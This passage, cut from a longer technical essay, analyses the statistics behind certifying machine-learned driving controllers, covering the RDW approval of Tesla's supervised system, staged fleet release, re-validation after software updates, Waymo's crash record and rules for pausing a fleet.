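| B and C | 1 per 100 million hours | 120 million | 300 million |
| A | 1 per 10 million hours | 12 million | 30 million |

The required hours are the failure-free hours needed to show with 70% confidence that a component's failure rate is within the limit. They equal 1.2 divided by the permitted rate, since −ln(1 − 0.70) is 1.2. A component exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of passing, and one with twice the permitted rate has a 9% chance. That is a lenient test for a component that could kill somebody, although the limits themselves are very strict.

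A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would take a little over three years to accumulate 1.2 billion hours, so the route suits mass-produced parts that rarely change. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come to about 11 million hours, less than 1% of the class D requirement.

For a learned controller, the definition of an incident is a bigger problem than the number of hours. A broken sensor usually triggers a warning or a repair, but if a network fails to recognise a pedestrian who then steps back in time, the failure may go unnoticed and unrecorded. If the manufacturer hears of only one incident in ten, an incident-free record supports a limit ten times looser than the one in the table. The record also applies only to similar use, so a record from motorways is not evidence for city traffic.

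### Automatic landing

For decades, aviation authorities have approved automatic landing systems on the basis of simulation backed by flight tests. EASA's rules for landing in poor visibility limit the probability of each kind of bad touchdown. Averaged over all conditions, at most about one landing in a million may touch down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway, or with the outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centreline. If one condition, such as the wind, is at its worst permitted value while the others vary normally, the limit is about one in 100,000.

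The worst-condition limit would be useful for learned controllers too. Suppose the strongest permitted wind occurs in one landing in 10,000, and a controller touches down too early in one of every 1,000 landings in that wind. This adds only one early touchdown per 10 million landings to the average, but the rate in that wind is 100 times the worst-condition limit.

Manufacturers cannot fly 3 million test landings, so engineers simulate landings with varying wind, weight and guidance signals, and use flight tests to check the simulator. They can also extrapolate from the spread of touchdown points. If the points follow a bell curve centred 400 metres past the start of the runway, with a standard deviation of 70 metres, about 0.6 landings in a million would touch down before the 60-metre point. If the true standard deviation is 80 metres, the figure is about 11 in a million, and 100 test flights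 are barely enough to distinguish the two.

Extrapolating from a bell curve is reasonable for a conventional autopilot, which corrects errors by known equations and whose touchdown points tend to form one smooth cluster. For a learned controller, this method has the same weakness as extrapolating from near misses, because a rare combination of sensor readings could cause a short landing that the cluster does not predict. Engineers would instead have to count failures in at least 3 million simulated landings, and the number of real landings would limit how far they could trust the simulator.

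### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On April 10, 2026, RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a learned system that steers, brakes and accelerates. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but remain responsible, and sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. The approval falls under UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, with more than 400 requirements, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026). The Commission's example of one death per 10 million hours does not apply here because it concerns fully automated vehicles.

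The approval also started an EU procedure for new technologies, according to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency. The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands, but other countries can recognise it, and member states vote on whether to extend it to the whole EU.

In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW reports that it carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with it in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

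RDW doesn't say how many of its test runs ended in a failure. If none did, and if they were a random sample of real driving, they would show at 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 334 runs. For the distances, the same calculation gives these limits on any event that never occurred:

| Evidence | Distance | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Compared with Dutch road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
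| European data before approval | 1.8 million km | 1.7 per million km | about 330 times as high |
| Dutch driving until mid-June | 24 million km | 1.25 per 10 million km | about 25 times as high |
| Distance needed to match the Dutch rate | 600 million km | 5 per billion km | the same |

The comparison uses a rough Dutch rate of five deaths per billion vehicle kilometres, based on just under 700 deaths and about 140 billion kilometres a year. At that rate, 24 million kilometres of driving would produce 0.12 deaths on average, so a record without a death was likely whether or not the system helped. Even if the system had made driving five times as deadly, the chance of no deaths would have been 55%.

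The table also assumes that no event occurred. RDW does not define a "relevant" incident, and "no relevant incidents" does not mean no collisions. EVwire reports that Tesla counted three collisions in 7 million kilometres of Dutch driving off the highways. That count gives an upper limit of about 1.1 collisions per million kilometres.

### Comparing the cars

RDW compared data from the test cars with data from recent Tesla models without the system. This is a better benchmark than the national average, which includes old cars without modern safety equipment. However, 1.8 million kilometres is a short distance for comparing crash rates. At the US rate of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, about 3.7 such crashes would be expected over that distance. Only a crash-free record would show at 95% confidence that the system did better, and a system that halved the crash rate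 would have a 16% chance of such a record. RDW may have compared more frequent events, such as hard braking, but it has not published which events it used.

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW self-published safety statistics that independent researchers called misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). RDW rejected the criticism, saying it had checked whether the data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and that its own experts had reviewed Tesla's analysis (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

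RDW may be right about the data, but the comparison could still be weak if the two groups of cars had different drivers or roads, or too few crashes. RDW's claim also became more modest, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in June.

### A human in the loop

All these kilometres measure the system and its driver together. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, a record of 24 million kilometres without a crash is consistent with one dangerous error every 80,000 kilometres. Drivers who stopped watching would then crash about that often, so the record can't justify using the system without supervision.

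The number of times drivers took over to prevent a crash would be more informative about the controller. According to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026), RDW has not published that number and by late November had still found no relevant incidents requiring its intervention. *« Pas d'incidents pertinents »* (San Vicente, 2026) repeats the June figure of 24 million kilometres. If driving had continued at the same pace, the total by late November would have been about 84 million, enough for an upper limit of about 36 events per billion kilometres, which is still seven times the Dutch death rate.

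The system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, has also changed since its approval. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the maximum margin by which the system can exceed speed limits from 50% to 10%. The change probably makes the cars safer, but the kilometres driven before it don't exactly represent the current version.

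### The questions from road-safety campaigners

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asks for evidence that the system adds safety beyond the automatic braking and lane-keeping equipment already mandatory in Europe. It cites American insurance research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

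ETSC asked how the car determines that the driver's hands are available, what happens if the driver is holding a phone, and how much hands-off driving slows reactions. It also asked how RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. US investigators had found overreliance to be a factor in two fatal crashes. Other questions covered night driving, testing in other countries, which version of the rules applied, monitoring after approval, and two US investigations of Tesla's system. One is about the system's failure to detect when glare or other conditions impair its cameras, and the other is about traffic violations such as running red lights.

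RDW has not published a point-by-point reply, but its June explanation, which followed a debate in the Dutch parliament, covers some of the questions. In it, RDW describes the road types and weather in its tests and says Tesla has to report monthly instead of yearly. RDW had already said in April that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. That is a reason not to apply American crash rates to Europe, but it doesn't show that the European version handles glare better. The explanation gives no figures for night driving, reaction times or overreliance, and RDW says it can't always publish details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

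The question about overreliance deserves the most attention because the early Dutch driving data provide little evidence on it. The cars averaged only 600 kilometres each over about two months, and drivers may become careless only after a long period without trouble. The driving also took place between April and mid-June, so it included almost no snow or ice. Traficom was therefore right to assess the system specifically for Finnish conditions.

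In June, ETSC's director, Avenoso, urged the transport ministers of countries that had not yet recognised the approval to wait for credible safety evidence from Dutch roads (*ETSC Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*). By then the Danish road authority had recognised it, although a Danish motoring association reported a serious error in the system's behaviour, according to ETSC (2026). Credible evidence arguably requires cars on the road, and a provisional approval with monthly reports is a way to collect it. That is a good argument for the Dutch approval, but a weaker one for the countries that followed, unless they see the reports.

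### What an approval certifies

Under the Commission's 2022 regulation, an authority that accepts the manufacturer's evidence judges the remaining risk acceptable for entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life. The certificate records that a competent body found the argument convincing and that the vehicle passed the tests that body chose, but it does not include a failure rate measured by the authority.

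Engineers know how brake discs fail and can test for those failures directly, and the approval authority has decades of experience with similar parts. For a learned controller, the authority has to accept that the manufacturer's tests cover failures nobody can list. The authority's own spot checks can expose a careless manufacturer or a false description of the system, but they are unlikely to find a failure that occurs once in a million kilometres.

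The Dutch certificate is even narrower. It covers a controller with an attentive driver, so it is not evidence for a driverless Tesla.

EU member states may vote on extending the approval on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) describes how hard Tesla has been pressing European governments to accept the system. Before voting, the member states should ask how many kilometres drivers have covered with each software version, how often they had to take over to prevent a crash, how many collisions occurred, and which of those collisions RDW considered relevant. RDW is best placed to answer because it receives Tesla's monthly reports.

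## Releasing in stages, and testing again after a change

A developer can release a controller in stages. If the first ten cars run for long enough without a failure, their record supports a release to 100, whose record then supports a larger release. Developers of autonomous vehicles commonly work this way. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how fast a fleet can grow on such evidence.

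Staged release helps because most of a new controller's risk comes from the chance that its assessors are wrong about it. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) considered a system that is 90% likely to have a one in 10 million chance of an accident per mission and 10% likely to have a one in 100 chance. The average risk is about one in 1,000 per mission, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the system has the higher accident rate. After 500 missions without an accident, the average risk would fall to about one in 135,000, because a system with the higher rate would have had less than a 1% chance of completing them all safely.

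### How much operation a clean record supports

Bishop and colleagues calculate the probability that the fleet will get through its next stage without a failure, which is less demanding than proving that the failure rate is below a limit.

In the simplest version, the assessor starts with a probability P that the controller has no dangerous faults at all. Suppose the fleet has had no failures so far, and the next stage is k times as long as all operation to date. If a faulty controller had a chance x of getting this far, it has a chance xᵏ⁺¹ of getting through the next stage as well. The probability that the next stage has no failure is therefore

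[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest answer, as in other forms of conservative Bayesian inference. A very dangerous controller would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one will probably survive the next stage too, so the worst case lies in between. With P at 80% and k at 3, the worst x is about 0.61. The clean record lowers the probability that the controller is faulty from 20% to 13%. A faulty controller would have a 78% chance of failing in the next stage, so the overall risk of failure in that stage is about 10%.

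The answer depends only on P and k. Bishop and colleagues tabulate the prior probability an assessor needs:

| Length of the next stage, relative to all operation so far | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Half | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Three times | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Ten times | 86% | 93% | 99% |

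If the next stage is ten times as long as the record, the record adds little, because the assessor needs to be almost as sure before seeing it as after. It adds much more when the next stage is short.

The formula cannot justify the first stage, because there is no record yet. With P at 80%, the worst-case risk of a failure in that stage is 20%, no matter how few cars take part. A developer can reduce that risk by putting trained safety drivers in the first cars.

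### A worked schedule

In one example from Bishop and colleagues, the assessor is 80% confident that a car causes no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. The assessor wants a 90% chance that each new stage will be accident-free, which allows stages three times as long as the record. Each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month.

| Month | Cars on the road | Accident-free car-months before it | Further car-months the record supports |
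|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 onwards | 9 | 13 | 39 |

From month 4, the nine cars can run for another 4.3 months before the assessor has to look again. This schedule is slightly cautious, because the record would have supported 12 cars in month 3.

The formula assumes that the controller may be free of faults, which is hard to believe of a car that relies on machine learning. Bishop and colleagues say the approximation is good enough for about the first 100 car-months, in which a car that just meets the accident limit has a 1% chance of an accident. For longer periods, the assessor needs better evidence from simulation and verification.

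A growing fleet uses up its allowance of further operation faster than a fixed one. Suppose five vehicles for a closed site, such as a mine, run for two years, and their record supports five times as much further operation. The same five vehicles could run for another ten years, but if the factory adds ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the allowance above 15 months. If a fleet adds vehicles at a constant rate and its record supports k times as much operation as it has already accumulated, the allowance lasts √(k + 1) − 1 times the time since production began.

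Test evidence supports a release only if the controller and its operating conditions stay the same. A summer of testing without failures does not support a release in winter, and a single test car can't cover every region where the fleet will operate.

One accident also removes all the confidence the method has built up. Bishop and colleagues find this reasonable if the accident happens early, because a car that meets a limit of one accident per 100 million kilometres has only a one in 1,000 chance of an accident in its first 100,000. After 10 million kilometres, that chance is about 10%, while a car ten times as dangerous would have a 63% chance. An accident by then suggests the car is too dangerous but could still be bad luck, and the method cannot weigh the two possibilities.

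### The public supplies the test

The ethical objection is that pedestrians and other drivers around the first cars become test subjects without having agreed to it. They bear the risk while the developer collects the evidence.

Defenders of staged release reply that no affordable test before release can show a low death rate, so the choice is how many people to expose to the risk. Suppose the car in the schedule is 100 times as dangerous as the assessor hopes, with one accident per million kilometres. The fleet drives 130,000 kilometres in its first three months, so we would expect 0.13 accidents. If the developer had released 10,000 cars in the first month, we would expect 100 accidents.

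Waiting also leads to more deaths if the controller is better than human drivers, as in the RAND study that Waymo cites. But that argument concerns total deaths, so it offers little to a pedestrian hit by an early car. It also assumes that the controller is better, which is what the first stages are meant to test. Strigini (2023) observed that people may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents but are uneasy when that probability is uncertain. The uncertainty is greatest for people who encounter the first cars.

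The reply is convincing if the first stage is small, the developer can stop the fleet immediately, and the public can see the evidence it helped to produce. Developers rarely meet the last condition. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) points out that US companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes but not the miles those cars drive, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

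### When the controller changes

Strictly speaking, a retrained controller is a new system, so its count of failure-free miles restarts at zero. Betschinske and colleagues apply this rule when a system is modified after a hazardous event during a test. Under this rule, at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reports, one version would have to drive for about 68 weeks without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than the 2025 US average.

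The old version's record is useful evidence about the new version, but it would be rash to count it in full. Bishop and colleagues warn that a learned system's failure rate may rise and fall over repeated repairs with no clear improvement.

In their 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues treat the question as one of belief. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers if the assessor began 90% sure that it was 100 times safer. The further miles that the new version needs to reach the same confidence depend on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one:

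- If the assessor is certain, it needs no further miles.
- If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a death.
- If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million (their formula gives 177 million).

We can reproduce the last figure from the least favourable prior. Under this prior, there is a 70% probability that both versions exactly meet the goal, a 10% probability that both just miss the human limit, and a 20% probability that the old version is almost perfect but the new one just misses the limit. The old version's clean miles are strong evidence only against the 10% case, so the odds that the new version is safe enough rise to just 2.8 to 1. Raising them to 19 to 1 takes another 177 million miles.

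### When more evidence raises the requirement

An assessor who ignored the old version and was 90% sure that the new one met the goal would need only 69 million miles. This lower figure doesn't show that using the old record makes the task harder, because the two calculations start from different beliefs. In the two-version calculation, the assessor has no direct belief about the new version, only an 80% belief that it is no worse than the old one. An assessor who can defend both beliefs should use both.

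A longer clean record for the old version can also raise the requirement. These figures follow from the formula in the study:

| Old version's miles without a death | Miles the new version needs, if 99% sure it is no worse | Miles it needs, if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 19 million | 177 million |
| 200 million | 0 | 164 million |
| 1 billion | 0 | 167 million |
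| 10 billion | 0 | 258 million |
| 20 billion | 59 million | 359 million |

At first, the old version's clean miles make it less likely that both versions are dangerous. After billions of clean miles, the record is better than we would expect even from a car that exactly meets the goal, so the old version was probably almost perfect. The least favourable prior assumes that the new version is worse in that case. No company has driven far enough for this effect to matter for claims about deaths, but it can appear much sooner for claims about more frequent events.

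The table also shows how much it matters whether an assessor is 80% or 99% sure that an update is no worse than its predecessor. A company's record of past updates could justify 99% confidence, but under a uniform prior it would need to contain 98 updates, none worse than its predecessor. Simulating the old and new versions in the same scenarios gives more direct evidence, within the limits of the simulator.

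### Moving to another place or season

Zhao and colleagues' calculation also applies to a controller that moves from one city to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, from August 2026, develops it for an unchanged car in a single city, using winter driving to support a claim about summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in no more than one in 10,000 scenarios, in winter and in summer alike, and wants to claim a summer failure rate of no more than one in 1,000. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. On that basis, the assessor is 90% sure that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter.

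The paper reports that after 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor's confidence is 84.4% with no winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. According to the paper, those winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones.

These confidence levels look too high. With no winter evidence, the two-point calculation that gave the 69 million miles gives a confidence of 82.7%. With 1,000 winter scenarios, a prior consistent with the stated beliefs gives only about 85%. The exchange rate is still low, because under that prior 1,000 winter scenarios count as much as about 160 summer ones.

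Several existing rules rely on a changed system being no worse than the old one. The paper mentions the transport principle that a new system must be at least equivalent overall, the US test of "substantial equivalence" for medical products, and the proven-in-use route in ISO 26262. None specifies how much the old evidence should count when the assessor has some doubt.

### Rules on updates

UN Regulation No. 156 already covers how manufacturers manage software updates. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" to the UN working group on AI in vehicles. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, it would regulate how a manufacturer handles its data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, instead of setting technical requirements for the model, so authorities would not need to write AI tests for each product or re-approve model updates.

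There is a good case for certifying the manufacturer's process instead of repeating a short set of track tests for every update, because the tests would add little evidence and would delay repairs. But it would be hard to justify 99% confidence in a particular update from that certificate alone.

An authority could instead waive re-approval on condition that the manufacturer states how sure it is that the update is no worse than the previous version and why, releases it in stages, and reports the miles and crashes of each version separately. The Dutch vehicle authority already receives monthly reports from Tesla, so it could ask for these figures now.

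Japan raised a related problem in the same month, in a paper for the UN group on automated driving. Investigators have trouble reproducing an end-to-end model's behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Manufacturers will also find it hard to argue that a change to such a model affects only one kind of situation.

American rules are further behind. NHTSA is collecting comments on new voluntary guidance until July 2027. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases and on monitoring and improving systems after release.

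### What Waymo's miles establish

Waymo has the largest published record of any driverless service, with 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The table compares its cars with the human benchmark for the same areas. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers |
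|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 182 | about 1,023 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |

The 82% injury reduction is far too large to be luck, so any serious doubt has to be about the benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, but without this correction the reduction would still be about 74%. *Rise of the machines*, an independent IIHS study covering about 50 million of these miles, found 81% fewer injury crashes. For all crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall and only 35% in San Francisco.

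The record is not yet long enough to compare death rates reliably. At the 2025 national rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just show, at 95% confidence, a death rate no higher than theirs.

These miles also come from many software versions. Waymo defends combining them, arguing that splitting the data reduces its statistical power and that researchers routinely combine data on several manufacturers' emergency brakes. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety, but not for judging a new release. Waymo uses its safety case for that.

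Still, the record of earlier versions is useful evidence about the next one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, and Waymo has reported 82% fewer at 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 707 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark through March, and the total was 841 by June. The reduction over the roughly 50 million miles in between was therefore similar, between 80% and 86% allowing for rounding, provided that Waymo did not revise its earlier figures.

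Waymo's injury rate also varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 to 6.71. This supports releases in similar cities, but it provides little evidence about driving in snow, because none of the current cities gets much of it.

Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for each software version. The crash reports that companies file with NHTSA name the version, but Waymo publishes its mileage by city, not by version. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) had to estimate even the total mileage for its study period, at 100 to 130 million miles, which gave 4.8 to 6.3 reported crashes per million miles. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, had no version data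 for Waymo's test cars, so they assumed that cars that entered service at about the same time ran the same software.

If Waymo changed its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have about 65 injury crashes over that distance, so a month of driving could be enough to show a version's advantage in injuries. They would have between three and four serious crashes, so a month with none could be barely enough to show an advantage. A month would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

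### When to pause

A combined record can hide a bad update. Suppose a new version doubles Waymo's injury rate and drives 4 million miles. The overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. The developer therefore has to count each version's crashes separately and decide in advance how many will trigger a pause:

| Miles on the new version | Injury crashes expected if nothing changed | Pause at | Chance of a needless pause | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
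|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 2.7 | 6 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 million | 5.4 | 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 14 million | 9.4 | 15 | 6% | 84% |

A developer who checks at all three points has at most about a 16% chance of pausing needlessly. That risk is reasonable, since a needless pause interrupts some service, while failing to pause when needed leads to injuries. Serious crashes are too rare for this method. At Waymo's current rate, reliably detecting a doubling would take more than 800 million miles.

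The developer also needs triggers that do not depend on a count of crashes:

- The car causes a death or serious injury in a stage when a controller that met its limit would have had less than a 10% chance of one.
- A failure recurs after the company has repaired it, as happened when Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses.
- The cars meet conditions that the evidence does not cover, such as the first snow of the year. The developer can limit this pause to the affected area.
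- Remote staff can no longer answer the cars' requests in time.
- The logs stop recording the software version or the miles driven, because the stage then produces no usable evidence.
- The fleet has used up the operation that its record supports, and nobody has reviewed the results.

Near misses can give an earlier warning. A European Commission paper tested near-miss indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a crash was compared with a stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead identified the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. These indicators are accurate enough to prompt an investigation. The results do not show that a version that follows closely more often will also crash more often, so a normal near-miss rate should not cancel a pause that another trigger has started.

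If the problem behind a pause began with an update, the developer can keep cars on the road by reinstalling the previous version, whose record still counts as long as the conditions have not changed. This works only if the developer has kept that version ready to run and can switch the whole fleet back quickly.
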